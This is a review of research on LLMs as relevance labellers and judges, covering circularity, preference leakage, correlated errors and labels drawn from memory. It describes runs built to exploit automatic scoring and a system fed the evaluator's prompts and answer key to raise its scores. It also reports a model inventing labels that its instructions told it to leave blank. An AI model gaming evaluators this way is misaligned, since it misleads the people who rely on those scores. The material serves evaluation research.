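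### Agreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the same runs in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They point out that very weak systems raise tau because they are easy to tell from strong ones. Tau is 0.89 for all 75 systems, which implies that about 150 of the 2,775 pairs swap places. Without the 15 weakest systems, tau falls to 0.84, which implies about 140 swaps among 1,770 pairs. The 15 weakest systems therefore add about a thousand pairs but hardly any swaps.

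Among the top 20 systems, tau is 0.51, which means that UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' labels put roughly 47 of the 190 pairs of systems in opposite orders. The system ranked first using UMBRELA's labels came fifth using the assessors', and the assessors' top system came sixth using UMBRELA's. This matters because researchers usually want to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

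Some of this fall is unavoidable because the best systems are harder to separate by any method. If the scores followed a bell curve, keeping only the top 20 would lower tau from 0.89 to about 0.75, by a rough calculation. The rest of the fall could come from bias in the labels, or from the leading systems having closer scores than a bell curve would predict. Grades from a second team of assessors on the same passages would help distinguish these explanations, but neither paper includes them. Clarke and Dietz note that the 27 queries came without error bars and that some of the differences could be noise.

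Their second piece of evidence is a run that Clarke's own team built to exploit automatic scoring. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded passages in pairs, and the team ranked them mainly by those comparisons. The run came 5th by UMBRELA's judgements and 28th by the assessors'.

The same team also submitted a more ordinary run, which re-ordered the track's baseline ranking by an LLM's grades. Re-ordering moved it up from 9th place to 4th under the assessors' judgements, and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's. So using an LLM to rank passages doesn't always produce a large gap between the automatic and human scores.

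### When every system uses the labeller

Clarke and Dietz then simulated everybody adopting UMBRELA. They re-ranked each run by UMBRELA's grades, leaving passages with equal grades in their original order. The re-ranked runs also scored consistently better under the assessors' judgements. Clarke and Dietz thus concede that developers who build UMBRELA into a search engine are likely to improve it.

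They next scored the re-ranked runs with the same grades that had determined their order. If the run in the three-passage example had sorted its passages by a labeller's grades of 3, 2 and 0, it would score a perfect 1.00 by the labeller's grades but 0.68 by the assessors'. In the real results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the assessors' judgements.

Agreement on the order of the systems also fell.

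| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Pairs swapped | Tau, re-ranked runs | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 8% | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% | 0.44 | 28% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 22% | 0.49 | 26% |
| Top 10 | – | – | 0.38 | 31% |
| Top 5 | – | – | −0.40 | 70% |

The tau of −0.40 means little by itself, because five systems make only ten pairs and a random ordering would give a tau of −0.40 or lower about 24% of the time.

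The fall from 0.84 to 0.63 is better evidence, but circularity may not explain all of it. Sorting every run by the same grades makes the runs more alike, and similar runs are harder to put in order by any method. Among the top 20, where the original runs were already close together, re-ranking lowered tau by only 0.07. A useful control would be to re-rank all the runs with an equally good system unrelated to UMBRELA and measure how far tau falls.

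Circularity certainly removes information. Once a run is sorted by UMBRELA's grades, its UMBRELA score depends only on which passages it contains. A developer could then make a real improvement to the ordering, and the score would not rise.

The simulation also assumes that every system adopts the labeller at once. It is more likely that only some would, and the ranking could then be less fair, because UMBRELA would raise the adopters' scores by more than they had improved and place them above systems that people prefer. An example is the run that ranked 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human judgements.

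### Labellers that favour language-model rankers

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) looked directly for this kind of favouritism. They took the top 100 passages found by BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and re-ranked them with seven LLM-based systems. They also built artificial rankings from the assessors' own grades, one perfect and others with deliberate errors. Then they scored all the rankings with Gemini models using UMBRELA's prompt. These are some of the NDCG scores for the 2019 queries.

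| Ranking | By assessors | By Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 re-ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash re-ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect order by assessors' grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Same, with the best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

Both artificial rankings scored above every LLM re-ranker on the assessors' grades but below them on Gemini's. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers.

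The comparison is circular in both directions, which makes it less clear than it looks. The "perfect" ranking follows the assessors' grades exactly, including mistakes such as a top grade for a passage about the Thai flag, so it is bound to do well when it is scored with those same grades. A second group of assessors might also have placed it lower. Without a second set of grades, we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from Gemini's bias and how much from errors in the original grades.

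Gemini's grades do much better on the eight real systems (BM25 and the seven re-rankers). The published scores give a tau between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the assessors of 0.86 for the 2019 queries and 0.79 for the 2020 queries. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro put the Gemini-based re-ranker first in both years, while the assessors put it first in 2019 and third in 2020.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested the claim that ranking and judging are the same task by using ranking systems as labellers. They converted the outputs of eight re-rankers, from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families, into labels of relevant or not relevant. The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of the comparisons. Over five years of TREC data, Rank1-7B, a fairly small model, had a kappa with the assessors of 0.38 to 0.48, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for UMBRELA. This is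 good evidence that a good re-ranker has the abilities that relevance labelling needs.

When used as a labeller, each re-ranker tended to give the highest scores to itself and its own family. Its high score for itself is almost mathematically guaranteed, because it ranks passages by its own relevance scores and the labeller made from it marks those above some cut-off as relevant. Its ranking therefore places every passage labelled relevant before all the others.

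MonoT5 and RankLLaMA each rated the other family second-best, and both rated Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to plain BM25. All three families were trained on the same collection of search data, so that shared source can't fully explain these preferences. Unlike the other two, Rank1 writes out its reasoning before answering, and Meng and colleagues describe the result as a bias against reasoning models. But the assessors also ranked Rank1 below RankLLaMA, so some of the low rating may be deserved.

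Even that is uncertain, because the assessors had not judged many of the passages that Rank1 chose. For the 2021 queries, they had judged 97% of the top ten results from RankLLaMA-7B but only 76% of those from Rank1-7B. Unjudged passages count against a system, so human judgements can also be unfair to a new kind of search engine.

### Systems that know the test

A developer may know more about an evaluation than which model does the labelling. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system can gain from such knowledge. Their system, Crucible, wrote reports with citations for the 19 requests in a 2024 TREC pilot. Assessors had written 10 to 20 questions for each request without help from an LLM, along with the answers a good report should cover. An automatic evaluator, Auto-ARGUE, used Llama 3.3 to check each sentence of a report against this answer key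 and the documents that sentence cited.

The researchers first let Crucible use the evaluator's prompts to discard sentences that would fail. In short reports, the share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 0.90 to 0.97, and the number of answer-key facts per sentence barely changed (0.448 to 0.460). They then gave Crucible the answer key to simulate a system that could guess it. Its coverage of the key rose by 42% to 65%.

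The reports may still have improved, since a report that answers the assessors' questions may well be more useful. The researchers compared one pair of reports themselves and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One commented that the citations in the filtered report seemed more faithful.

At TREC 2025, filtering raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a different track, where people checked the citations, the team's versions scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores were clearly too close together to distinguish the filtered versions.

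### How a validation expires

When Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA in 2024, few of the systems contained anything like it. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that such a test vouches for a labeller only on systems similar to those in the test. Her argument has four steps:

1. A labeller agrees with people about the current systems.
2. Developers therefore build it into new systems, or train new systems on its labels.
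3. The new systems really are better, so other developers follow.
4. The systems that now need scoring differ from those in the original test, and they differ in the respect that matters most, because they share the labeller's errors.

This can happen without anyone cheating and without any change in the labeller. The simulation is evidence for the fourth step, with the reservations above. The evidence for the third step is stronger, because the improvements were measured with human judgements.

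Dietz concludes that a labeller needs retesting in every evaluation cycle, on current systems and with fresh human judgements. She also recommends that evaluations use human-written material that an LLM could not guess, though she admits that such material is becoming harder to produce.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a resource that collects new queries and system outputs from several TREC tracks, with team names removed. Researchers can run their labellers on this material before the human judgements exist, so no model can have trained on those judgements. The organisers keep the official rankings secret and report only how well each labeller matched them. Researchers can also submit a labeller as working code, which the organisers can run again on later systems.

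The first results, on TREC 2025 data, are well below the 0.89 of 2024. Farzi and colleagues ran simple LLM labellers on two open models, and a formula that scores answers without an LLM, using their length and how well they match the query's words.

| Track and official score | Formula without an LLM | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, key facts covered | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DRAGUN, help in judging a news article | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
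| RAGTIME, facts covered | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

(The figures are Kendall's tau with the official ranking. The LLM labellers used UMBRELA's prompt for RAG and RAGTIME and a different one for DRAGUN.)

These figures show that a good result on one task may not carry over to another. On DRAGUN, a formula based on words and length beat both LLMs. The figures don't establish that UMBRELA is no longer valid, because the labellers graded whole written answers instead of passages and used older open models instead of GPT-4o, and either change could have lowered tau.

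The highest agreement, 0.69 on RAGTIME, is between two Llama models, because RAGTIME's official scores come from Auto-ARGUE running on Llama 3.3. Llama 3.1 did slightly better than Qwen2.5 on RAGTIME and slightly worse on the other two tracks. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the shared model family, although the differences are small.

### Hidden prompts and panels of labellers

An evaluator could try to prevent circularity by keeping the prompt secret or by averaging several labellers. Dietz and colleagues recommended such measures in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, including a majority vote that excludes any model related to the system being scored. Dietz has since argued that these safeguards are ineffective because developers can build them into their systems too. She offers no data for this claim, but some of the other studies are relevant to it.

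She seems to be right about hidden prompts. The run that came 5th and 28th used GPT-4o, like UMBRELA, but with a different prompt, so its makers didn't need UMBRELA's. Crucible gained fairly little from knowing the exact prompts. Keeping a prompt secret protects against little if a system can get most of the benefit by using the same model, or a similar one, for the same task. Keeping an answer key secret matters more, because Crucible gained a great deal from having one. Dietz, Li and colleagues therefore recommend blinded evaluation, in which developers never see the key.

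Kohli's study of nine models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391, allows a rough calculation for panels. Suppose that each labeller's error has a variance of 1 and that a search system copies one labeller exactly, including its errors. The shared error below is the covariance between the system's error and the error in the labels used to score it, which is the term bd in the earlier formula.

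| Labels that score the system | Shared error |
|---|---|
| From the labeller it copies | 1.00 |
| From one different labeller | 0.39 |
| Average of nine, including the one it copies | 0.46 |
| Average of nine different labellers | 0.39 |

Switching to a different labeller removes about 60% of the shared error, but adding eight more removes none of the rest. A panel still helps when nobody knows which labeller developers have copied, and it averages out errors that its members don't share. But a system that copies the whole panel shares all of the panel's remaining error, as Dietz says.

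Her claim therefore looks about right for a public panel but too strong for one whose members developers don't know. The calculation assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated. Kohli's models also judged whether one sentence follows from another, rather than relevance, so relevance errors may overlap more or less than this. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fröbe and colleagues whose title says that LLM relevance assessors "Agree With One Another More Than With Human Assessors", which suggests substantial overlap.

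None of these studies uses a panel of other models to score systems that rely on one labeller. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) page provides both the human and the UMBRELA judgements for such a test. Researchers could re-rank the 2024 runs with UMBRELA, score them with a panel of unrelated models and see whether tau with the human assessors recovers from 0.63.

### The reply from supporters of automatic judgements

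The main argument for LLM labels is that human judgements are too scarce. A large TREC campaign can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, and in 2024 the assessors judged 27 of 301 queries. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues add in *Judging the Judges* that LLM labels could help with new topics and where human annotators are hard to find.

Comparisons between systems are less precise when few queries have been judged. Suppose that the difference between two systems' scores varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 27 queries, the average difference has a standard error of 0.029, so the assessors couldn't reliably separate systems scoring 0.68 and 0.72. Over 301 queries, the standard error falls to 0.009, but adding queries doesn't reduce any bias the labels have in favour of one system. On these figures, 301 automatically judged queries give a more accurate comparison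 than 27 human-judged ones only if that bias is below about 0.028.

This suggests that automatic judgements could be the better choice for comparing two versions of a system that doesn't use an LLM for ranking, since there is little reason to expect the labels to favour either version. They would be a poor way to decide whether an LLM re-ranker beats an older method, because they might favour the re-ranker. LLM labels can also grade passages that the assessors never saw, which would help systems like Rank1, though the labels might favour those systems too.

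Supporters also question whether hired assessors should be the reference standard. *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bing method that UMBRELA reproduces. It notes that labels should ideally come from real searchers, and that the third-party labellers who usually supply them may be inaccurate. According to Balog and colleagues, the Bing researchers chose their prompt by how well its labels matched feedback from real searchers, and found that the model could do substantially better than third-party labellers. Agreement with searchers is a stronger reply to Clarke and Dietz than agreement with TREC assessors, because searchers' needs define relevance. Microsoft still regularly checks the model's labels against those of trained people, much as Dietz recommends.

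Some evaluations can avoid relevance labels. Dietz and colleagues describe how the design company Canva tests search over private files that its developers aren't allowed to read. An LLM invents a file, some files that are similar to it and some that aren't, and a query from a user trying to find the first file again. The correct result is known from the start, so no model has to judge relevance. The search engine itself contained no LLM, and Canva checked the improvements it found this way in later experiments with real users. The method works only for searches with one right answer, and the invented queries may differ from what people type, although Canva bases them on anonymised statistics about its users.

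## Language models graded by related language models

A search engine that contains its labeller can share the labeller's errors, and a chatbot can pick them up in training. Developers often have a large model write training data for a smaller one, then use the same large model or a close relative to judge the smaller one's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this raises the smaller model's scores in *Preference Leakage*. Preference leakage is their name for the part of a score that comes from a relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

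### Teachers, students and judges

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two small student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They chose the base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have included another model's answers.

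The students then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). For each pair of students, each judge chose which answer to each question was better. The two students in a pair began as the same model and learned from the same prompts, so only their teachers differed.

Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that model i's student wins when model j is the judge. The leakage score for teachers i and j is

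AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's student 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o judged, but only 36.8% of the time when Gemini judged. The average of the two is 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% above it. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o judged, and 63.2% is 16.9% above the average of those two. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

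If the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is about how many percentage points the win rate changes when the judge changes. A score of 20% is therefore enough to turn a 60–40 win into a 40–60 loss.

Comparing two judges on the same students is a good way to remove real differences in quality, because a better student should win more often with either judge. But it also removes any bias that the judges share. If both favoured long answers and GPT-4o's student wrote longer ones, that student would win too often with both, and the leakage score would be zero. The score also can't show which judge is biased, so Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Relative to these people's verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least.

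### How large the effect is

The scores below are averages over the two benchmarks. They include a later test that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
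| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The effect is large in most pairs but close to zero when Llama is paired with GPT-4o or Claude. The judges in those pairs may score each other's student models without bias, or they may give high scores to similar answers.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
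|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows test what the researchers call inheritance. A Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o wrote the training data for a second Mistral model, and GPT-4o judged the second model. The score hardly fell, even though GPT-4o had written none of that data. A developer who checks only which model wrote the training data could miss this kind of relationship.

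In the family rows, the teachers were still GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro in one test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the other. Li and colleagues attribute the second pair's low score to differences in architecture and training data. The judges' quality probably matters too, because a judge that picked answers at random would have a leakage score of zero even if it were related to the teacher.

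Small differences between these scores mean little, because the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7% when the researchers reworded the judges' instructions.

The student's size seems to matter only slightly. Among Llama 3 students, the score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion, and among Qwen 3 students it fell from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion. But the highest score, 35.4%, came from a Qwen 2.5 student with 3 billion parameters, which outscored two smaller students in its family. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur in every answer, such as formatting.

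How the student learned matters much more. The score was 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's answers, 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers that other models had written, and −2.7% when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. The score also rose steadily with the teacher's share of the training data, with no safe threshold.

### How this differs from favouring one's own output

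Earlier studies found that language models rate their own writing too highly, possibly because they recognise it. In these experiments, the judge never sees its own writing, so its preferences can affect the score only through another model's training.

The judges also couldn't reliably recognise their students. Asked which of two answers came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's score is so low that it could probably tell the students apart but tended to pick the wrong one. A small text classifier trained for the purpose named the right teacher out of three 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers do carry clear traces of their teachers.

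Much of this effect comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

A preference for one style isn't always a mistake. GPT-4o may format its answers in a certain way because people like it, in which case its student deserves some credit for doing the same. A further test used comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. The judge's rate of wrongly picking those answers was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting them, so at least some of the preference is error. Warning the judge to be impartial did not help (the gap was 18.3 points). A correction estimated from similar held-out comparisons reduced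 the gap to 7.3 points.

### Two labellers that are each right 80% of the time

Using a judge from a company with no connection to the evaluated model should remove most of the preference for a teacher's style, but the two models may still make the same factual errors. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) therefore proposes testing for independence by examining how models' errors overlap.

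Suppose two labellers each get 80% of yes-or-no items right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items. If their errors coincide completely, both are wrong on 20%. With an error correlation of r, both are wrong on a fraction 0.04 + 0.16r of items.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Labels agree | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 68% | 5.9% |
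| 0.07 | 5.1% | 70% | 7.3% |
| 0.42 | 10.7% | 81% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% |

If one of the two models serves as the answer key, the "labels agree" column gives the other model's score. That model's true accuracy is 80% in every row, but its score ranges from 68% to 100%. At a correlation of 0.375 the score would be exactly 80%, because the labeller's own mistakes would lower it by as much as the shared mistakes raised it. A realistic-looking score therefore does not show that the labeller is independent.

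### Overlap between companies

Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong may still choose different answers. Kim and colleagues estimated what makes them more likely to choose the same one. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points to that rate, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added 13.5. On a larger leaderboard of openly available models, coming from the same company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and greater accuracy added only 5.0. Using models from different companies therefore helps, but on the first leaderboard it mattered far less than the models' accuracy.

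Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. Models less accurate than the key scored too high, especially those from the same company, and more accurate models scored too low. An extreme example shows why. Suppose the key is right on 80% of questions, and when the key and another model are both wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time.

- A model that is 60% accurate, and wrong wherever the key is wrong, scores 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72%.
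- A model that is 90% accurate, and wrong only where the key is wrong, scores 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 86%.
- A perfect model scores 80%.

The perfect model loses to the one with 90% accuracy because it gets no credit for correcting the key.

Goel and colleagues tested judges that had no answer key. Their measure of similarity works like Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement comes from the two models' accuracies. For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, it is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of answers, their similarity is 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option, instead of only its final choice.)

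Nine judges then marked free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong. One judge, the largest Qwen 2.5 model, passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. The similarity measure comes from the same questions, so the most likely explanation is that a judge that would give a wrong answer itself accepts that answer from another model.

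Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers and found that better models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

### Newer models

The models in these 2025 studies are now old, but the pattern has persisted. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six leading models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with a labelled winner. Errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, so using different companies did not lower the correlation. The six models together were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07.

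Some of the 0.42 may come from mistakes in RewardBench. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the labels were wrong, two judges that each scored 89%, about the average here, would show an error correlation of 0.36 even if their own mistakes were independent. But wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation, because they would also produce some overlap with the openly available judges, and the study found very little. Kohli's nine models showed a similar correlation on items that each had labels from 100 people.

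*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates, a task closer to rating the sweetness of an ingredient. Errors correlated at 0.59 between estimates from different models and at 0.91 between estimates from the same model. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families. At a correlation of 0.59, estimates from even 30 models would carry less information than two independent estimates.

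*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 in forecasting, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Evidence from hard science questions is more limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude often gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but it had only 46 questions and the overlap could have been chance.

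Some wrong options are so plausible that nearly every model chooses them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair of models' agreement with how often other models pick the same wrong answer. This adjustment helps show whether two models are unusually closely related. It would be a mistake to use it to estimate how far a score is inflated, because an error that all models share inflates the score as much as one that only two share.

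Using a judge from another company therefore protects reasonably well against preference leakage, but poorly against mistakes that most good models make. A weaker, unrelated model may share fewer of those mistakes, but it will also make more of its own.

### Two models checking a third

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, relied on a cross-company check of this kind. They had three copies of a model talk to each other for up to 1,000 rounds without a set topic, and found that the vocabulary kept growing while the meaning stayed close to where it began. To measure meaning, they used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a vector, and calculated the distance between the vectors for different ten-round stretches.

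To check that this distance reflects meaning, Kong and colleagues gave 200 pairs of stretches of text to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The two models rated how similar each pair was in meaning, from 1 to 5, without seeing the distances or knowing which model had produced the text. Pairs that were further apart tended to get lower ratings, with rank correlations of −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5. The researchers call this "independent convergent evidence".

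The check does show that the distances aren't arbitrary. Two models that read the text itself, without seeing the distances, put the pairs in much the same order. They also gave nearly the same ratings when given 20 of the pairs again in reverse order.

It doesn't show that people would agree, because no person rated the pairs. The embedding and one of the raters come from OpenAI, and some of the conversations came from models closely related to the raters, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The OpenAI rater's scores matched the OpenAI embedding more closely than the other rater's did. However, when the two raters scored only whether the topics overlapped, the correlations were almost equal (−0.75 and −0.73), so there is little sign of bias towards a rater's own company.

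A notion of similarity that all three models share but that differs from people's is harder to rule out. The two raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.78. The method that nutrition researchers use for three instruments puts the embedding's correlation with true similarity at 0.89, assuming the three models' errors are independent. If the models' shared notion correlates at only 0.8 with people's judgments of similarity, the 0.89 falls to 0.71. The three published correlations would be the same in both cases.

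Another weakness is that Kong and colleagues drew the pairs from 15 conversations by five models without regard to which model or conversation each stretch came from. I estimate from the possible pairs that about 160 of the 200 would compare two different models, and only about 13 would compare two stretches of the same conversation. Yet the study's main measures compare a model only with itself, either within one conversation or between separate ones. The raters may have been good at telling different models' conversations apart and much worse at detecting a gradual change within one conversation.

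The check also included no human writing, although the study uses the same embedding to conclude that Reddit discussions are more varied than the models' conversations. People could test all of this at modest cost by rating a few hundred pairs, including Reddit pairs and many from within single conversations.

### Correct labels that test nothing

Even a dataset with no wrong labels can fail to test a judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* makes this argument about labels that record how an item was made. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a judge can spot exaggerated scientific claims. She asks a model to write a careful version and an exaggerated version of each claim, and labels them accordingly. Every label may be right, but if the exaggerated versions are also longer, a judge that only counts words will get a perfect score.

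The paper calls such a label "provenance-inherited". Each item x comes from some condition C, such as the prompt that produced it, and the label is a function of C rather than a judgment by someone who read x without knowing C. The paper defines a dataset's validation power as people's agreement with its labels minus the agreement reached by the best predictor that sees only surface features, such as length and punctuation.

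In one dataset of this kind, which some of the same researchers had built, a surface-only predictor chose the right answer in 99.6% of 5,078 pairs. Its chance-corrected agreement was 0.993, so the validation power is at most 0.007. A score of 99% on that dataset therefore doesn't show how well, if at all, a judge understands the claims.

The preference-leakage experiments show that this could easily happen with ordinary chatbot answers, because a simple classifier could usually identify which teacher a student had learned from. If a dataset always labelled one teacher's student as better, a judge could score well by recognising that teacher's style, and a judge related to the teacher would have an advantage.

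Public benchmarks are much less affected. The surface-only predictor was right on 62.4% of pairs in RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. RewardBench was designed to keep judges from succeeding by picking the longer answer, but picking the shorter one is now right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which deliberately presents each answer in three styles, was the least affected, with the predictor right on 54.7% of pairs.

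One result, from MT-Bench, goes against the argument. Its labels are human votes, which should be harder to predict from surface features, but the predictor matched 67.4% of them, a higher share than in any other public set. People may prefer longer answers, or better answers may tend to be longer. A label that can be predicted from surface features can therefore still be correct and useful, but a judge's agreement with it needs to be compared with a surface-only predictor's.

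The paper tested seven judges on small edits to scientific claims. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of edits that left the meaning alone, but changed it on only 32% of edits that made a claim broader or more certain. Separate families of models wrote, checked and judged the edits, but three people decided whether each edit changed what the claim said, because otherwise the test might have missed a blind spot common to all the models. The paper has not yet measured how far language-model labels exaggerate a judge's accuracy, which would take another round of human labelling.

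## Labels the model remembers instead of reading

Gemini rated the sweetness of ingredients from memory, because its prompt gave only their names. But researchers often want to know what a particular document contains, and then anything the labeller adds from memory is an error, even if it is true.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave three models short texts about a named person and asked for the person's occupation, country of residence, age bracket and gender. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine". Some of the names belonged to celebrities.

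### The matched-name design

Wang and Song chose 995 people from the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia and took facts about four attributes of each person from Wikidata, a public database. They wrote several texts for each person. Some contradicted the facts, either outright, such as by describing a celebrity as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, or through hints such as "fixes leaking pipes". Others left out all four attributes and mentioned only something like joining a choir.

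Each text appeared with the celebrity's name and with up to four control names. One control shared the celebrity's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated invented name suited to the same region and gender. The rest of the text was identical, so any consistent difference in the labels had to come from the name. The controls also help distinguish recall of a particular person from a guess based on the surname's origin, since a model that guessed would treat the celebrity and the same-surname control alike, while one that recalled the person would respond only to the exact name.

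The models recognised 93% to 99% of the celebrities when asked about them directly. But in the main test, no model ever gave the remembered label when the text contradicted it. The results were different when the text contained no answer.

| Attribute missing from the text | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Age bracket | 0% | 0% | 14.9% |
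| Country | 0% | 0% | 6.8% |

(The figures show how often each model gave the remembered label for a celebrity's name, minus the rate for the invented name, which was zero.)

For example, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when the text said that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Control names that shared only a celebrity's first name or surname never triggered an unsupported label, and names one edit away did so about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that Luna was recalling particular people. Wang and Song also report no effect on occupation for celebrities Luna did not recognise, but there were only 14 of them. If the true rate were 17%, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no unsupported labels in a group that small.

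Luna filled the gap more often for real people than for invented names, by 30.7 percentage points for people who had been in the public eye continuously and by 7.3 points for those with a single month of attention. All three models often guessed gender from the first name, for celebrities and invented people alike, so Wang and Song left gender out of their main measure.

Two of the three models never made this mistake, so it is evidently avoidable. But a test in which text and memory conflict would not have identified the model that did. The texts were also only a sentence or two long, and the rates could be quite different on real documents.

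### True labels that measure the wrong thing

Luna gave 359 labels for occupation, age and country that the texts did not support, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. Checking these labels against Wikidata instead of the texts would therefore make Luna seem almost perfect.

This could distort a study's conclusions. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often newspapers state the occupation of the people they mention. She collects 1,000 stories about celebrities and 1,000 about unknown people, and 400 in each group state an occupation. If Luna fills in an occupation for 17% of the other 600 celebrity stories, it adds 102 labels, making the count 502 for celebrities and 400 for unknown people. The researcher would report that newspapers give more information about celebrities. Checking whether the labels are true would only make her more confident, because nearly all of them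 would be.

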